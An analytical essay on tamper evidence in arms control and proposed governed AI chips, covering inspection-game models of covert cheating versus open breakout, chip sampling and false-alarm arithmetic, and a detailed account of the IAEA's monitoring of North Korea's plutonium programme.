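# Open Breakout, Covert Cheating and the Limits of Tamper Evidence

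## What a seal can show, and two ways to break an agreement

A device or seal is tamper-evident if anyone who interferes with it leaves a trace that an inspector can find later. Nuclear inspectors and customs officers use tamper-evident seals, and researchers now propose building the same property into the chips that train AI systems. Tamper evidence works far better against offenders who need to hide what they did than against those who act openly. A thief who opens a sealed container, takes what is inside and fits a copy of the seal is relying on nobody noticing, so a seal that is hard to copy defeats the plan. But if a government cuts the same seal in front of an inspector, the inspector already knows about the breach and learns nothing more from the broken seal.

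Tamper evidence is easy to confuse with two other properties. Tamper resistance means that interference is hard, slow or costly. For example, UL, an American testing company, rates some safes at 15 or 30 minutes, which is how long the door holds out against skilled testers with common tools. Tamper response means that the device reacts to interference automatically. Some banks hide a dye pack in a bundle of notes, and the pack bursts and ruins the money soon after a robber carries it out. An example of tamper evidence is the plastic ring under the cap of a water bottle, which snaps when someone first opens the bottle but does not stop them from opening it.

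All three depend on people, though at different moments. A safe delays a thief, which helps only if a guard arrives before the thief gets in. The dye pack needs nobody at the moment of the robbery, but its designers had to foresee what a robbery would look like. The bottle ring depends on people the most. It works only if a shopper looks at the cap, knows what an unbroken ring looks like, and then refuses the bottle or complains to the shop.

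Arms control relies on inspectors to look for violations, and states bargain hard over how often inspectors may visit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, rather than seismologists' estimates. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. Finding someone to act on a violation is harder still. Inspectors can report a broken seal, but only governments can punish the offender, and they may disagree about what happened, have other business with the offender, or be afraid of it.

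### Covert cheating and open breakout

Covert cheating means breaking an agreement while pretending to keep it. The cheater wants the forbidden capability while keeping the benefits of membership, such as trade, aid and the other side's restraint. If exposed, it loses those benefits and perhaps the capability as well. The detection probability, which is the chance that others find a given act of cheating before it has served its purpose, is therefore very important. Tamper evidence raises that chance, as long as inspectors keep coming.

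Open breakout means breaking an agreement without hiding it, whether or not the state formally withdraws first. The detection probability is already 1, so a better seal cannot raise it. The government has concluded that the forbidden capability is worth more than the benefits of membership, or that other states will respond too late or too weakly to matter. Only the response it expects from those states can still deter it.

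Open breaks come in at least three forms, and they leave other states knowing quite different amounts.

The tidiest form of open breakout is legal withdrawal. Many arms control treaties have an exit clause. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which most states renounce nuclear weapons, lets a party leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its exit in 2003. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty forbade. A lawful exit counts as open breakout when the state leaves in order to do what it had promised not to do. Whether the exit is lawful makes some difference to how other states may respond, but it makes no difference to the seals, because the inspectors' right to check them normally ends when the state's membership does.

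A declared violation is messier, because the state stays in the agreement while announcing that it is exceeding a limit, usually with a legal argument. In July 2019, a little over a year after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Iran announced that its stock of enriched uranium had passed the deal's ceiling. It maintained that the deal allowed this in response to the American withdrawal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites, stayed and kept measuring the stock. Once a state has announced that it is over a limit, seals and cameras are no longer needed to reveal the violation, but they still help to show how far over the limit it is and how quickly the excess is growing.

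The remaining form is to refuse the inspectors while staying in the treaty. Iran did this too. In July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, it suspended cooperation with the IAEA but remained a party to the NPT. The agency could then no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. A refusal of this kind is open, but other governments cannot tell what the state is doing at its sites or whether the seals there are intact, which makes it harder for them to agree on a response. The refusing state can also describe the refusal as a procedural dispute and readmit the inspectors later.

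The same state can commit both kinds of breach in turn, cheating in secret until inspectors close in and then openly leaving the agreement. A seal is much more relevant to the secret cheating than to the open departure.

### Why AI chips are a target of governance

Training an advanced AI model takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips at once. This computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computation is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect it because big training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold it through export controls and licences on advanced chips, and regulators can measure it.

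The number matters more than it may seem to. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that came out in 2022, performs at most about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Suppose that a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak. The threshold then corresponds to

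$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ chip-seconds},$$

or roughly 290,000 chip-days. That is 10,000 chips for a month, or 1,000 chips for most of a year. Anyone who knows how many chips a state has, and how fast they are, can therefore put a rough ceiling on what it could train by a given date. Nothing comparable works for algorithms, which fit on a memory stick.

Few countries can make the most advanced chips. The supply chain lies in a small number of allied countries, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important partners for the United States. If those governments agreed, every leading chip could leave the factory with a governance mechanism inside it.

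Each of these advantages has a weakness. A power meter can reveal a large computing site, but as Ansari points out, it cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such monitoring. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise what they are doing. Chipmaking may also become less concentrated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to it while it built up its own industry, which he thought was many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China can decide whether the chips it designs and makes at home contain a seal that foreigners can read.

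### What a governed chip would be

A governed chip is an AI chip whose use is limited or monitored under a law, an export licence or an international agreement. Such chips already exist in a weak sense. Chinese buyers need an American licence to get Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip available to them. But the licence is a legal restriction on the buyer, and does not itself stop the chip from running if the buyer breaks its terms.

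The CNAS proposal would put a hardened security module in every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were genuine and up to date. Where the rules required one, it would also check for an operating licence, a cryptographic permission that expires unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews it. The module would block the chip if either check failed. The same hardware could let the chip's user prove to an outsider how much computation a training run had used, without handing over the data or the code.

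Companies already use much of this technology. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google checks remotely that the chips in its data centres remain uncompromised. But companies do not typically design commercial versions to withstand an attacker with ample money and physical access to the hardware, and a state that holds the chips has both. CNAS therefore sorts the settings for such chips into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial ones, and ties the defences needed to the setting.

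For the near term, CNAS recommends making the chips tamper-evident, which it considers sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Fuller tamper-proofing would come later and make the visits less necessary. Ansari, who sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by how ready they are, also argues for tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA's model rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This is a sensible standard for catching covert cheats, since perfect protection against a state's laboratories may be out of reach and requiring tampering to leave a lasting trace is less demanding. But both recommendations rely on inspectors' visits, which an export customer who wants the next shipment has reason to allow and a state that has decided to break out openly does not.

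The mechanisms are not ready either, and the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to build adequate hardware security, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use would have it. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip FLOP counting as research and development, with no working prototypes.

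### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement limits or verifies how much computation a state uses for AI. Governments mostly rely on developers' word even within their own countries. Ansari found no independent technical means of checking the training figures that companies report in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom. Any account of how a state would treat governed chips under a treaty is therefore a projection from the nuclear record and hardware engineering.

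Daley describes what such a treaty might contain. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. The treaty would provide warning but would not cap capability. In an open breakout, a state gives that warning itself by publicly abandoning the agreement, but the other side can no longer see what it does afterwards. Daley also concedes that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where there is none. A government that expects a lead in AI to be lasting and decisive has little reason to join, and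 one that comes to expect this after joining has a reason to leave.

The US and Chinese governments are talking, but about much less than this. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, though nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

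## How tamper evidence deters a state that wants to stay hidden

Tamper evidence deters a state only if the state expects to be punished for tampering. Punishment depends on several steps. Tampering with a chip must leave a trace, an inspector must examine that chip and recognise the trace, and other governments must conclude that the state did it on purpose and then punish it. A state that expects any one of these steps to fail will see little risk in cheating.

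Suppose a state has declared 100,000 governed chips under an agreement and wants to disable the computation counters on 1,000 of them so it can train a model in secret.

### From interference to inspection

The technicians may find a method that leaves no trace, since they have the chips and can practise on as many as they like. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya points out that an attacker can secretly test methods on replicas of the monitoring equipment, then use only those that have proved reliable. The draft therefore treats seals as one layer among several, alongside cameras, guards and a record of everyone who enters the data centre.

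The state may also leave the seals alone and use other chips. A seal on a declared chip does not help inspectors find a smuggled chip in a building they don't know about. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme there in the late 1980s. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older IAEA system failed repeatedly in this way, although every programme it missed was discovered or ended before it had produced a weapon. Baker found no known major failure of the stronger system that followed, but a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

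*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors count a data centre's chips against unique identifiers and compare its power draw with what the declared chips should use. Both checks can expose extra chips at a declared site, but neither helps with a secret one. The paper rates checking for tampering as easy, provided that the chips are properly tamper-evident.

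Someone then has to inspect the chips for traces of tampering. Ansari classes on-site inspection as usable today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous, so a trace may go unseen for months. The host may also influence what the inspectors see. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport, whose fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised them before they could check anyone. A government hosting inspectors at its own data centre knows when they arrive, and it will steer them towards untouched racks unless they pick the chips themselves, at random.

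### The covert adversary

Inspectors cannot examine 100,000 chips on every visit. Whether they need to depends on what sort of opponent they face, a question cryptographers have worked out for secure computation, which lets parties who distrust each other compute a joint result, such as the outcome of an electronic vote, without revealing their private inputs. Most earlier work assumed either a "semi-honest" opponent, who follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages than it should, or a "malicious" one, who may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest opponents are fast but protect against very little, and protocols for malicious ones were usually too slow to use.

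*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defines a covert adversary as one that is willing to cheat, but not if others are likely to catch it. Its examples are businesses, politicians and diplomats that would find it too embarrassing to be caught. The definition uses a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If an adversary's strategy gives it a probability $q$ of cheating successfully, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least $\varepsilon q$. The requirement depends on $q$ because an adversary may cheat only occasionally, and no protocol can catch it half the time if it behaves honestly 99 times in 100.

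The definition allows cheating to succeed, so an adversary that does not mind exposure can cheat and may learn everyone's secrets. Aumann and Lindell offer three versions of the definition, and only the strictest ensures that a cheater who is caught learns nothing. They compare letting a caught cheater keep what it learned to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest.

The saving in cost comes from random checks. In their protocol, one party must send the other an encrypted version of the computation, which it could have built dishonestly. So it sends $\ell$ versions. The receiver picks all but one at random, opens them to check that they are sound, and uses the one left over. A sender who corrupts a single version escapes only if the receiver happens to leave that version unopened, which has a probability of $1/\ell$. A further safeguard, which splits each input bit into $m$ pieces,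 brings the deterrence factor to

$$\varepsilon = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\ell}\right)\left(1 - 2^{\,1-m}\right).$$

Three versions and three pieces give $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and ten of each give about 0.9. Communication grows in proportion to $\ell$. Communication in a competing protocol of the time, which withstood malicious opponents, grew with a parameter that had to be at least 680.

The same reasoning applies to chips. Every chip must withstand every attack by a malicious opponent, but a covert one can be deterred if inspectors would probably notice at least one of the 1,000 altered chips, because finding one exposes the whole scheme. Cankaya's design relies on this weaker requirement, and so assumes that states inside an agreement will want to stay hidden.

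### How many chips inspectors have to check

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are altered, a chip picked at random is untouched with probability 0.99. Inspectors who examine 300 random chips, and who always recognise tampering when they see it, find at least one altered chip with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

If each examination detects tampering only half the time, the chance of finding it on any one chip falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the chance of finding at least one tampered chip among 300 is $1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 0.78$. Examining 600 chips would bring that chance back to 95 per cent.

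The sample size inspectors need depends on the share of chips the state has altered, and hardly at all on the total number. If 10,000 of a million chips were altered, the same sample of 300 would do. If the state alters only 100 chips in 100,000, a sample of 300 finds one just 26 per cent of the time, and inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. But 100 chips are also much less useful to the state. At the training speed assumed earlier for an H100, they would need about eight years to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times as long as 1,000 chips. Inspectors can therefore size the sample to detect the smallest violation that would matter, though they will have to enlarge it as chips get faster.

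The figure of 78 per cent is correct only if the inspectors' test misses each tampered-with chip independently of the others. A state would more likely use one method on all 1,000 chips, and the test may be unable to detect that method. If there is an even chance of this, the probability of detection is half of 95 per cent, or about 48 per cent, and examining every chip in the country would raise it only to 50. The inspectors therefore need a different test more than a larger sample. They could take some chips apart, but in a four-level scheme for AI audits that Ansari describes, destructive testing of hardware belongs to the highest level, which the scheme's designers consider not yet feasible.

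### Telling a cheat from a malfunction

An inspector who finds a failed chip does not know why it failed. As Cankaya notes, a mismatch in the monitoring data could come from deliberate evasion, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or from software that misclassified an unusual case. This attribution problem lets a state tamper in a way that resembles a common fault, and blame the fault if anyone notices. But if the other side treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will not last long.

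Even rare faults can cause false alarms when inspectors examine many chips. Suppose that one untouched chip in 1,000 fails inspection because it looks tampered with. A sample of 300 chips from an honest state would then contain at least one failure 26 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, before the visit, other governments put the chance of cheating on this scale at 10 per cent. If they learn only that at least one chip failed, they should raise that estimate to about 29 per cent. The state is still probably innocent, and few governments would impose sanctions on that basis. Three failures in the same sample would be far stronger evidence, because ordinary faults would produce that many in fewer than one in 200 visits.

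Aumann and Lindell's definitions require "detection accuracy", which means that the protocol must almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, a real cheater could dismiss an accusation as an anomaly. The definitions also require all the honest parties to agree on who cheated, since they cannot punish anyone if they disagree.

Their definitions may count a party that stops halfway as a cheat, which seems harsh if its computer has simply crashed. They answer that everyone can save their work to disk before each step and restart after a crash, so a machine that breaks down beyond recovery at the critical moment looks very suspicious. An agreement on chips could borrow the idea by obliging states to keep every failed chip for examination and counting a missing chip as a violation. That would remove the easiest excuse, but it would not help against tampering that perfectly imitates a fault.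 Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear verdict of error or malice. Cankaya has not yet set out those steps in the draft and asks readers how to design them.

### When hidden cheating stops paying

Mathematicians have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s under the name of inspection games. The earliest work, according to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, dealt with a ban on nuclear tests. The simplest version needs only three quantities. Let $G$ be what the state gains from cheating that stays hidden, $L$ what it loses if others expose and punish it, and $p$ the detection probability. Complying counts as zero. Cheating in secret is then worth

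$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

on average, which is less than zero when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Avenhaus derives the same condition in terms of the chance of escaping detection. Only the ratio of $G$ to $L$ matters, which helps because nobody can measure either well. If, for illustration, $G = 10$ and $L = 30$, $p$ has to exceed 0.25. If other governments could agree only on a penalty of $L = 5$, $p$ would have to exceed 0.67.

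The $p$ in this formula has to be the probability that every step succeeds, from detection through attribution. If inspectors find altered chips 95 per cent of the time, but other governments accept the finding as proof of cheating only half the time, then $p$ is about 0.48.

False alarms weaken deterrence further because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest state faces a false accusation with probability $\alpha$, at a cost of $F$ each time, complying is worth $-\alpha F$ instead of zero, and the condition becomes

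$$p > \frac{G + \alpha F}{G+L}.$$

With the 26 per cent from above and $F = 10$, the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.32. Avenhaus also found that steady compliance cannot last if false alarms harm the inspector too and the inspector decides afresh each time whether to inspect. An inspector who was sure the state was complying would skip the inspection to avoid false alarms, and the state would then have an incentive to cheat. The remedy, which Avenhaus takes from Avenhaus and Canty's *Compliance Quantified*, is for the inspector to announce an inspection scheme in advance and be bound by it. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, in *Inspection games*, regard such a commitment as a natural part of inspection in general. A treaty that fixes the number of inspections, regardless of relations between the parties, has much the same effect.

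*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause the development of frontier AI. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2, and a secret advance that the other country discovers in time is worth 1.0. A country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered in time, so complying is the better choice when the chance of timely discovery is above $0.7/2.2$, or about 32 per cent. The penalty for being discovered is that the other country resumes its own development. This threat is believable because racing gives that country 1.0, while continuing to wait gives it only 0.6.

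Gan assumed these payoffs rather than estimating them, so neither the 32 per cent nor the 25 per cent above is a forecast. The example does show that deterrence may need only a modest chance of detection. But at the threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and cutting that to 5 per cent would take about eight times as much monitoring. Governments that rely on the lower level of monitoring therefore depend on having judged the other side's motives correctly.

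### Evidence that comes too late

So far $p$ has been the chance of catching the cheat before the cheating has served its purpose. A lasting trace may well be found later, and inspection theorists have modelled late discovery in two ways, which *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) calls "playing for time" and "critical time".

A state that wants to stay hidden gains more the longer its cheating goes unnoticed. Avenhaus's example is a facility with a thorough inspection at the end of each year that is certain to uncover any cheating. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a full year of cheating, the state complies even without other inspections. If inspectors add one reliable visit during the year, the penalty needs to be only half of a year's gain, because the state can cheat for about six months at most. If the state cannot tell when that visit takes place, a penalty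 of 37 per cent of a year's gain is enough.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) defines critical time as the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. In these models, a violator benefits as much from being discovered late as from never being discovered. The IAEA has set critical times for nuclear materials according to how long a state would need to turn them into weapon parts, from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. AI training would often require a short critical time. If 10,000 chips can finish a large training run in a month, an inspector who comes once a year will usually find the broken seals after the model has been trained.

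Late evidence can still have some deterrent value, because other states can punish the cheat afterwards. Take $G = 10$ and $L = 30$ again, and suppose that inspectors have a 0.2 probability of catching the cheating in time. Hidden cheating is then worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2$, so the state gains by cheating. If the state expects later punishment to reduce its gain from success by 4, the value drops to $0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 30 = -1.2$, and it is better off complying. Other governments would have to impose that punishment on a state that already has what it wanted and may be more dangerous to punish as a result.

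### The open alternative

The deterrence condition compares hidden cheating with compliance, but a state can also break the agreement openly. Let $B$ be its gain from doing so and $R$ the cost of the response it expects. The open break is worth

$$B - R,$$

and $p$ does not appear in it. $B$ will usually be smaller than $G$, because rivals who know about the break can start to catch up. $R$ may be smaller than $L$, because a state that chooses its own moment can stockpile supplies, prepare a legal argument and line up friends.

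If $G = 10$ and $L = 30$ as before, and $B = 8$ and $R = 5$, the open break is worth 3 whatever the inspectors do, and hidden cheating is worth $10 - 40p$. These values are again only illustrative.

| Detection probability | Hidden cheating | Open break | Compliance | Best choice for the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Cheat in secret |
| 0.20 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Break openly |
| 0.30 | −2 | 3 | 0 | Break openly |
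| 0.95 | −28 | 3 | 0 | Break openly |

Hidden cheating becomes worse than compliance only above $p = 0.25$, but it becomes worse than an open break once $p$ passes 0.175, the point where $10 - 40p = 3$. If better seals and more inspectors raise $p$ past that point, the state breaks the agreement openly instead of secretly. This still helps, because the state gets 3 where it might have had 6 or more, and everyone else knows about the break from the first day. But it doesn't keep the state in the agreement, which would require $R$ to be larger than $B$.

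The example also overstates how well the seals deter cheating, because it assumes that a state caught cheating has to accept the full loss of 30. The state might leave the agreement instead. If it can do so on the same terms as before, being caught leaves it with 3, and hidden cheating is worth $10(1-p) + 3p = 10 - 7p$. That is more than 3 for every $p$ below 1, so even with very good seals, the state's best plan is to start in secret and leave openly if it is caught.

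Raising $R$ to 9 would make walking out worth −1, so no state would start by walking out. But a state caught cheating could still walk out and lose 1 instead of 30, so other governments cannot make it lose more for cheating than they can for leaving. Deterring secret cheating would then take a detection probability above $10/11$, or about 0.91. Bringing that threshold back down to 0.25 would require raising $R$ to 38.

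## North Korea: hidden diversion, then open withdrawal

North Korea broke its nuclear commitments both secretly and openly. It appears to have separated plutonium in secret, and when inspectors pressed to find out how much, it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It then let the IAEA seal and film its plutonium plants for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. It later cut the seals in front of the inspectors and left the treaty. Because the IAEA monitored the same buildings throughout, we can compare how useful its evidence was in each case.

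### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement, the contract that lets the IAEA inspect a member's nuclear material, came into force only on 10 April 1992. By then a small reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang, had been running for about six years without inspectors. Reactors of this type turn some of their uranium fuel into plutonium. To use the plutonium in a bomb, technicians must first dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. At the same site, North Korea had nearly finished a reprocessing plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

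In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel there once, in 1990, using a few damaged rods. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) puts the declared yield at 90 grams of plutonium, and Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, puts it at about 100 grams. Either amount is far too small for a weapon.

Albright describes how the IAEA checked the claim. Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the enclosed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories measured the americium-241 in the smears. Americium-241 forms as plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so each separation restarts the clock, and $t$ years later the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

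$$\frac{N_{\mathrm{Am}}}{N_{\mathrm{Pu}}} = 2^{\,t/14.3} - 1.$$

Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The smears indicated separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one.

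The laboratories also compared the plutonium with the waste. Plutonium from a single batch of fuel should contain the same proportions of isotopes wherever it ends up. But the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium North Korea had handed over for sampling. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the two were like "two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that there was other plutonium and waste that North Korea had not declared.

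These tests could not show how much was missing, because they measure ratios, which are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. According to Albright, inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed extra fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have taken fuel out of the Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded kilograms. It had an opportunity in 1989, when the reactor shut down for 70 days, long enough to unload at least half of the core. Inspection findings and intelligence together suggested that North Korea might have 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. Albright warned that such estimates could be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one who guessed too low.

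North Korea denied all of it. In a document for the 1995 NPT conference (United Nations, 1995), it blamed an error in the agency's calculations and said its scientists had poured plutonium solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this account could explain a few of the mismatches, but not the glove box measurements.

### The refused inspection and the first notice of withdrawal

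The waste could have settled the matter, and it is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Thirteen kilograms would leave 2,600 cubic metres, slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon where the waste might be. One looked like a standard Soviet-style waste store, which North Korea had since covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The other was a two-storey building whose lower floor was hidden by banked-up soil. IAEA officials had visited that building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, and had taken it for a one-storey military store. They had no equipment that could detect a basement.

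On 9 February 1993, after months of polite requests, Blix demanded access to both sites through a special inspection. The safeguards agreement allows one when the information a state has provided is not adequate for the agency to do its job. The agency had never before used this power against an undeclared site. Under the articles quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency has to consult the state and obtain access by agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare access "essential and urgent", which obliges the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can only report it to the Security Council.

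North Korea refused access to the sites, saying they were military, and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA replied that the safeguards agreement remained binding for the three months of notice, but North Korea still turned the agency's inspectors away. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. According to a history on a United Nations website, the Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply and to reconsider its withdrawal. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in a joint statement with the United States.

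The inspectors had therefore caught a hidden breach, or at least a false declaration, within about a year of arriving. North Korea then threatened to leave, and got direct talks with Washington without opening either site.

The reactor's fuel rods could also have revealed what happened in 1989. A rod absorbs more radiation the longer it stays in a reactor, so measuring a few hundred rods from known positions in the core would have shown whether the original fuel was still there, as North Korea insisted. In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the reactor and refused to let inspectors choose rods and set them aside. It offered to let them sample the rods later from the storage pond, when nobody could have told where in the core each one had been. It had told the IAEA that unloading would take two months, but it used a new machine, worked around the clock, and had removed almost half of the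 fuel by 27 May. On 2 June the IAEA announced that it was too late to select the rods.

Inspectors watched much of this happen. North Korea stopped pretending to cooperate on the one question that mattered, and its open breach also spoiled the evidence of its earlier, secret breach.

### The freeze, and what lay outside it

The unloaded fuel contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, plus or minus 8, which Albright estimated was enough for four or five weapons. Washington broke off talks and sought sanctions in the Security Council, but China and Japan opposed them. The IAEA suspended technical aid worth about $250,000 a year, and North Korea resigned from the agency, though not from its safeguards agreement. Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003) reports that Bill Clinton said in 2002 that his administration had also drawn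 up plans to attack the reactors and had told North Korea about them. In June 1994 former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and talks resumed.

Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactor, its reprocessing plant, its fuel factory and two larger reactors under construction. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. It would also supply 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year while they were being built (Kerr, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). KEDO, a consortium led by the United States with South Korea, Japan and later the European Union, ran the reactor project and the oil deliveries.

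The IAEA put seals on the frozen plants and filmed them day and night with 15 cameras. Inspectors worked in pairs from a guesthouse at Yongbyon, normally for two weeks at a time, according to the IAEA. They usually told their hosts the evening before which facilities they would visit, but they also made some inspections with less than an hour's notice.

North Korea made no plutonium while the freeze lasted, from 1994 to 2002, and the inspectors could prove it. The spent fuel from 1994 stayed in its pond throughout. Without the freeze, the small reactor could have produced about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and the two larger ones would have increased that more than tenfold.

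But the freeze did not settle whether North Korea's 1992 declaration was accurate. North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at the frozen plants or make some of the measurements they wanted, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011). Seventeen rounds of technical talks brought no progress on the main issues, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003). The Agreed Framework had postponed the problem by requiring full compliance only before KEDO delivered the first key nuclear components of the new reactors. By 2002, delivery was due in mid-2005. The agency had calculated that it would need three to four years to verify the 1992 declaration, so the work should already have begun, but North Korea refused to discuss it. If North Korea had hidden plutonium, it would soon have to admit it or lose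 the reactors.

The freeze also covered only plutonium. A bomb can instead use highly enriched uranium, which is made in a different kind of plant and needs no reactor. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret enrichment programme when an American delegation confronted them. North Korea denied having said so. The IAEA wrote twice to ask whether the report was accurate and got no answer. Its seals and cameras could not help because none were at the suspected enrichment site, whose location was unknown.

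Later events support the American charge at least in part. The United Nations' *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) notes that North Korea revealed in November 2010 that it had been pursuing enrichment. That does not show how far the work had progressed in 2002, or what the officials said in the meeting. KEDO suspended the oil shipments on 14 November 2002 without resolving either question.

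### Ten days in December

On 12 December 2002 North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was ending the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. It said it would remove them itself if the agency was slow to act. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, asked it not to. North Korea argued that the freeze was a bargain with Washington and did not concern the agency. ElBaradei answered that the safeguards agreement still required some of the equipment, with or without a freeze, and proposed that experts meet to work out which. The letters appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

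North Korea did not accept the offer. On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut all the seals at the spent fuel pond, which held over 8,000 rods, and disabled the cameras there. It cut seals at the fuel factory on 23 December and had done the same at the reprocessing plant by the 24th. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave the country, and the last two left on 31 December.

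The inspectors had watched the North Koreans cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors took home the recordings and the metal seals. The seals had been cut, so no laboratory needed to examine them for signs of tampering.

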